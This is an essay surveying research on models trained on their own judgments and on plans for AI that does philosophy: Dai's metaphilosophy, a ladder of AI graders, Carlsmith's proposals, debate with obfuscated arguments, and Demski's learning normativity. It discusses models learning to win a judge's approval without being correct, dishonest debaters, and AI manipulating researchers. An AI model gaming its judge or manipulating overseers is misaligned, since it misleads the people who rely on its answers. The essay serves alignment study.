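A model that improves by training on its own judgments may already have been better at judging answers than at writing them. A person may recognise a good melody without being able to compose one, and could learn to compose by keeping only their better attempts. If so, the judge should be able to tell good answers from bad ones before training starts, and a frozen copy of it should be about as useful as one that keeps learning. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between the two, which suggests that the useful judgment was there from the start. But the skills aren't fully separate. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to check its answers also improved the answers it wrote.

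The model's errors may also have averaged out. If it gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent attempts will be right about 75% of the time. Training on the majority answer could teach the model to do as well in one attempt. We could test this by comparing single answers from the trained model with majority votes from the untrained one. If they are equally accurate, the training has only removed the need for repeated attempts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that majority-vote training mainly improved single answers in this way, and that mistaken votes on different questions partly cancel out when one update combines many questions. Training on true answers still gave better results in the end.

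On questions that the model gets right only 40% of the time, taking a majority vote of 11 attempts lowers accuracy to about 25%.

Finally, the model may have learned to produce answers that its judge scores highly, whether or not they are correct. In that case, we would expect the judge's scores to rise faster than an independent measure of quality, and the judge to accept more wrong answers than before, as happened in Zhou's experiment. Another model's approval isn't a sufficiently independent measure, because both models can accept the same wrong answers.

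More than one explanation can be true of the same run. Rentschler and Roberts's model first became more accurate and later learned to produce answers the judge rated highly, so a short experiment would have missed the second stage. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims about self-improvement, cites research in which very weak training signals still produced gains. A gain alone therefore doesn't show that the model's judgments were informative, so it also helps to include a comparison run with nearly meaningless rewards.

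The results from 2024 don't clearly favour any of the three. Agreement with human rankings improved in the first study, which suggests some real progress in judging. But GPT-4 may have the same biases as the trained models, and the meta-judge increasingly preferred high scores, which looks like drift.

### Why mathematics may be a misleading guide

Researchers noticed the drift in these experiments because they knew the correct answers. If a model were trained on its own judgments of objections to utilitarianism, its scores could rise in the same way, but nobody could look up whether the objections had improved.

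The remedies also depend on features of mathematics. Zhou's judge writes down a number and accepts only answers that match it. A judge of philosophical arguments could write down its own conclusion first, but a good argument may support a different one, and if the judge rejected every such argument, no argument could correct its mistakes. He et al. point out that many general tasks also lack suitable criteria for voting, since it is not obvious when to count two differently worded essays as the same answer.

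Even when we can count votes among a model's answers, agreement may be weaker evidence of correctness on conceptual questions than in arithmetic. A sum has a huge number of possible wrong answers, so independent mistakes rarely coincide. But many conceptual questions have only a few popular answers, and a model may repeatedly choose the same wrong one because it has learned the same bad argument from many texts.

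Expert ratings like those in LMCA could replace the true answers that Rentschler and Roberts gave their judge. They might prevent the model from winning approval with empty phrases, which the experts would rate low, but not from winning it with bad arguments that fool the experts too.

Researchers could also take arguments that people on both sides consider good and insert a known mistake, such as using a word in two senses. If a judge became worse during training at telling the originals from the altered versions, that would be evidence of drift, even if nobody knew which conclusions were true. The test would cover only the kinds of mistake that people already know how to recognise.

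## Plans for AI that does philosophy before its standards are settled

Wei Dai, who is known for his work in cryptography, worries about kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. He would like people to solve metaphilosophy before they rely on AI for philosophical questions. By solving metaphilosophy, he means understanding what we do when we do philosophy at least as well as we understand what mathematicians and scientists do. Others think that developers can start from the standards people already have and improve them along the way.

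### A debate that may never end

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but philosophers answer each argument with a counterargument, and Dai thinks there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough. He compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change what it has already printed. It solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final.

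People who had such a computer and didn't understand it might train another machine to copy its visible behaviour. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts to explain why this could fail:

- A. People propose ideas, arguments and objections.
- B. They evaluate the ones they have.
- C. What they learn changes how they do A and B.

A judge model trained on expert ratings, such as those in LMCA, copies only part B. Developers could then search for the arguments the model rates highest. Dai thinks this might work, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out A and C is safe in the long run. There is little data for learning A, and nobody can record C because it happens in people's heads.

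*Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) sets out what the builders of a very powerful AI could do about unsolved philosophical problems:

- They could solve the problems first and program in the answers. But they would have to foresee every philosophical question the AI will ever face.
- They could have the AI use the minds of human philosophers as a "black box", without understanding what the philosophers do. This is hard to test or repair, and some designs need an extremely powerful AI just to work out what the philosophers would conclude, so nobody could safely try out a weak version first.
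- They could understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an algorithm, a "white box".

One reader replied that people could build and test the black box separately, for example by simulating the brains of a research team. Dai answered that dangerous AI would probably arrive before such simulations were good enough. He thought the white box might be the most promising option but wasn't hopeful about it. Ten years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he reported that he was making little progress and almost nobody else was trying.

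The white-box approach still faces the regress, because people have to use their current philosophical reasoning to tell whether an algorithm captures good philosophical reasoning. Dai would prefer to correct that reasoning by giving able researchers and philosophers a safe place to think, with no deadline. He too would start from unproved standards, but he wants people to examine them before an AI acts on them.

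A reader of the 2023 post objected that there may be no right way to do philosophy. He added that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular feedback from the world, and that he expected to learn more by building a company. Dai granted that there might be no right way, but asked which philosophical questions building a company would help answer. Another reader thought the lack of a right way would make the work more urgent, because people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing the work to something smarter than they are.

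### Errors nobody knows to test for

In the discussion of the 2019 post, a commenter proposed building increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they keep agreeing with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that all the models could fail on "entire classes of philosophical problems", and that nobody would test for this because nobody had noticed those problems yet. People have missed problems in this way too. Before anyone had thought of "This sentence is not true", someone testing the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says would have found nothing wrong with it.

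Dai's own plan faces this danger too, since unhurried philosophers could also overlook a whole class of problems. But they would have more time to discover their mistake, and less would depend on it in the meantime.

A quicker plan is to train an AI to give philosophical answers that people find plausible. But people who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies plausible, depending on which they encounter first. Analytic philosophers, who value explicit argument, and followers of Jacques Derrida often regard each other's work as bad philosophy, and an AI could learn to please either group.

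If such training teaches an AI to make its bad answers as plausible as its good ones, plausibility is no longer evidence that an answer is good, just as the approval of Zhou's judge became nearly worthless as evidence after training. It would be better to train the AI some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to detect errors.

Developers could train an AI to do philosophy by having it imitate philosophers, rewarding it for consistency, or rewarding it for right answers where people are confident. Each of these methods seems to rely on somebody's opinion of what good reasoning looks like, but developers can still avoid selecting every answer for its appeal. For example, they could train the AI on mathematics and forecasting and use philosophers' ratings only for testing. The test would gradually lose its value if they kept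 changing the training until the ratings improved.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), Dai compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators did badly at the time. Anyone can see that a hand with six fingers is wrong, and developers can always photograph more hands. Good philosophy is harder to recognise and much slower to produce. He fears AI will seem to get better at philosophy without getting good enough, and that people will then start to trust it.

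### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* while visiting the research organisation Forethought, is more hopeful, and thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, not for philosophy, yet people know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the part of the universe we can see. Developers who deliberately aim at good philosophical reasoning might do better than evolution did by accident.

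One of the essay's proposals is an "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on how well they reason.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the AIs, until some reason better than most philosophers.
3. These AIs grade the next generation, which developers improve in the same way.
4. That generation grades the one after it, and so on.

The first philosophers supply the starting standards, and each later generation can correct errors the previous one missed. Graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own views, though a sufficiently absurd conclusion is evidence that the reasoning went wrong. Developers could also build several such series of generations and trust the conclusions on which they converge.

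The plan works only if graders can recognise reasoning that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they generally can, since it's easier to see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to write like him. A reader on Forethought's website asked why anyone should believe this. A weak chess player can recognise a stronger one by losing to them, but philosophy has no test that clear. Even in mathematics, recognising good work isn't always easier than producing it. Zhou's model could solve most school problems itself but still accepted most of the wrong solutions it was shown.

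Small risks of failure would also add up. If each generation had a 5% chance of passing on a serious mistake that no later generation could detect, the chance of getting through 20 generations without one would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Bentham's Bulldog raises the worry that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, so that more skill would never make them agree. The essay's reply is that people with enough competence in biology can see that evolution is true, and people with enough competence in philosophy may be able to see moral truths in the same way. But biologists also have fossils and DNA, which could have contradicted the theory. Agreement between ladders would be a weaker check, especially if they all started from the same philosophers' grades or the same training texts.

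Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, is arguably more promising. Developers would train several AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", which set out, for example, how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. They would score the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the best ones philosophical questions. Unlike the ladder, this plan begins with an independent check, because a bad constitution would lead to bad forecasts.

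Schurz's forecaster also scores methods by their records, but always learns eventually whether each forecast was right. Shulman's plan applies the scores to questions whose answers we never get to check. Two constitutions that differ only about ethics could have identical records in science, much as "green" and "grue" both fit all the emeralds observed so far. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may differ between questions we can check and questions we can't, but doubts that any other approach would bring us closer to being assured of right answers.

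In the discussion on Forethought's website, a reader suggested adjusting for such differences instead of just extrapolating from the scores. The author agreed to add philosophical questions whose answers people are confident about. The reader pointed out that people would still need a way to decide which answers count as right. This is Chisholm's problem again, and adding questions people are confident about is the particularist's answer to it.

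### Starting from how people reason now

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people need to "take the next few steps well", as they always have, rather than settle in advance what good philosophy is. He treats philosophy largely as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, most people agree that brainwashing is manipulation, but it is less clear whether the concept covers an AI that can predict a listener's every reaction and might influence her just by choosing which fact to mention first. Since there may be no objectively correct way to extend ethical concepts, Carlsmith wants AIs to do it in ways that people would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy".

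An AI would have to be able to reason this way and be disposed to do it. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to have the ability eventually, because they will know how people would extend their concepts. He thinks the main difficulty is getting them to actually reason like this. An AI could understand perfectly what people mean by manipulation yet rely on some other concept when deciding what to say.

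The starting standards are people's own judgments and practices. To correct them, Carlsmith suggests:

- collecting examples of people reasoning well about real decisions, not just academic papers;
- having the best human philosophers evaluate arguments that they couldn't have written;
- using AI to help people evaluate work that is beyond them;
- letting AIs reflect on their principles in a contained setting and observing where they end up;
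- examining how an AI reached its answer, and not only the answer.

He admits that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects where experiments are difficult. People can't yet check a prediction about 2040, but they can check the same forecaster's predictions about next year. Similarly, if they can't test whether a powerful AI is safe, they can test similar safety arguments on weaker systems. By contrast, no later result shows whether an ethical conclusion was right. People can record whether opinions converge, but the shared opinion may be mistaken.

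He still thinks the problem is manageable, partly because people don't have to solve all of it at once. They don't need subtle philosophy to recognise that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, escape its developers' control or lie about its motives. Developers could therefore build AIs that avoid these things first, then use them to work on harder questions, such as how to govern space. Many philosophical mistakes also do no lasting harm. For example, people can disagree for centuries about what counts as a lie and still live together.

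Manipulation is an awkward case for this plan, as Carlsmith acknowledges. AIs that help with research will already be able to manipulate the researchers, so they need a good concept of manipulation before they can safely help anyone improve that concept. They can't always just ask a person whether something is manipulative, because an AI may know that the person will answer "that's fine" to one phrasing of the question and "that's manipulative" to another.

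Carlsmith partly answers this by arguing that the AI's concept needs to be close enough to ours only in the cases that actually arise, and only while people rely on that AI. Two honest people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be trustworthy. But he accepts that small differences matter most in unusual cases, and an AI with great influence over people will create many of those. His plan seems sensible for decisions people can notice and reverse, but a successful manipulator may leave them unable to do either.

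### Letting two AIs argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to help people judge work that is beyond their abilities. Two AIs defend different answers to a question, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that false claims would be easier to notice when an equally able opponent pointed them out.

The judge can decide a debate by checking one small claim instead of following the whole argument. Suppose a debater supports its answer with ten claims, each of these with ten more, and each of those with another ten, making 1,000 claims at the lowest level. The opponent attacks one of the first ten, then one of the ten that support it, then one of the ten below that, and the judge checks only this last claim. If the opponent can always find the false claim, lying is a losing strategy. Irving and his co-authors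 showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle some questions that would otherwise take far longer.

In a debate, the judge supplies the starting standards, and the debaters' objections correct the judge's first impressions. The standards need to cover only small steps, but the judge must get those steps right and ignore style. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read, after a debate between two models that had. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the models' help. But the debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story, and a debate about utilitarianism has no such text to quote.

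In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present an argument so large that nobody, including the debater, knows where its mistake is. Suppose the debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two different primes. The smaller prime lies between 2 and the square root of the number. The debater divides this range into ten parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor.

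Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The opponent may know that the number isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without finding the factors, but it has to guess which claim to attack. If the debater divides the chosen part into ten twice more, the opponent has one chance in 1,000 of guessing correctly all three times. Otherwise it attacks a true claim and loses.

The judge can't solve this by believing an opponent who says "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. In this example, the honest debater could teach the judge one of the quick tests, but there may be no such test for a long philosophical argument in which the meaning of "person" shifts slightly from step to step.

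In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in which the opponent states how probable each claim is, instead of having to find the false one. In the example, it could say that each part of the range has some chance of containing the factor. They prove that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its rival, as long as the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities.

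Some long arguments fail this condition. If 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 90%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is about 37%. Few people could tell a 99.99% step from a 99.9% one. Dai's doubt that any fixed number of rounds can settle philosophical questions also remains. Debate can expose only mistakes that the judge recognises when somebody points them out. If the judge's standards are wrong, both debaters will learn to argue by those standards.

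### Learning when every correction may be wrong

Abram Demski proposes a system that could learn even from a judge with bad standards. His *Learning Normativity* (2020) asks how an AI could learn how it should act and think when no source of guidance is fully reliable. He compares the task to learning a language. People make grammatical mistakes, teachers sometimes correct things that were right, and nobody can state all the rules of English. Children still learn it, and some come to write better than their teachers.

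The system would start with people's examples, rules and corrections, and treat all of them as fallible evidence. It would also have to learn how to interpret them. Suppose a teacher grades arguments, and half of the pass-or-fail grades she gives just before lunch turn out to be wrong. The system should stop relying on those grades, including the ones it has already learned from. If the teacher insists that she is careful before lunch, the system should treat her claim as evidence about how to interpret her grades, which may also be wrong.

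A separate component added to learn how to interpret feedback might itself have faults, and *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that adding another to oversee it only moves the problem up a level. Demski wants a single system in which people can correct any part, and in which a lesson learned at one level, such as preferring simple explanations, carries over to the others. People could also criticise how the system reached an answer, even if they couldn't fault the answer itself.

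His first attempt uses *quantilizers*, which are programs that score options from a fairly safe source and pick at random from a top fraction of them, such as the best-scoring 1%. If one option in 10,000 is disastrous, the chance of picking a disaster from that 1% is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1%, even if the scoring ranks all the disasters at the top. With that ranking, a program that always chose the highest-scoring option would choose a disaster every time.

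In Demski's version, each option is a package containing an answer, a way of scoring packages, a source of packages and a fraction. The system draws three packages and takes the scoring method from one, the source from another and the fraction from the third. It uses these to choose a new package, and repeats this until another round would not change the probabilities of the results. Many sets of probabilities meet this condition, and some are bad, so human feedback has to steer the system by changing which packages it is likely to start with.

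Demski identifies two serious faults in this design. Once the system has used a piece of feedback to change these probabilities, it can't reinterpret that feedback, so it would keep trusting the grades from before lunch. Harmful packages at the start could also select successors that look safe but contain subtle bugs, and then disappear, so people who inspected the final result would no longer find the packages responsible.

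*Normativity*, a companion post, explains how Demski hopes to deal with the regress. He is less concerned with the need to justify every standard than with our uncertainty about every standard, including standards for dealing with uncertainty. A system can manage this uncertainty without first reaching a level beyond doubt. He wants a level of oversight that also oversees itself, so that adding another level should bring in nothing the system couldn't already question. He compares this to adding one more number to the infinite list 1, 2, 3, …, which doesn't make the list any larger.

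A commenter called Bunthut objected that this would still be a formal system with fixed assumptions, so it couldn't revise all of its beliefs. Demski replied that a programmable computer also has fixed hardware but can run almost any program. He accepts that something must stay fixed and wants that part to assume as little as possible. For example, the system should be able to learn new ways of choosing between hypotheses instead of always using one rule for updating probabilities.

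Nobody yet knows how such a system should learn. Demski explains in a comment on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that how much the system trusts a hypothesis could depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis, as happened to Connie when she applied conciliationism to itself. Her calculation settled on an answer, but a system that uses many hypotheses to evaluate one another might settle on any of many different answers, or never settle.

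The freedom to reinterpret feedback is also dangerous, because a system that began with a perverse way of reading corrections could take each one as praise, just as a counter-inductive reasoner takes each failure as evidence that it will succeed next time. Demski argues that the system must therefore start with simple, trustworthy interpretations of what people tell it. He hopes, but has not proved, that it would then interpret later corrections well enough to keep improving.
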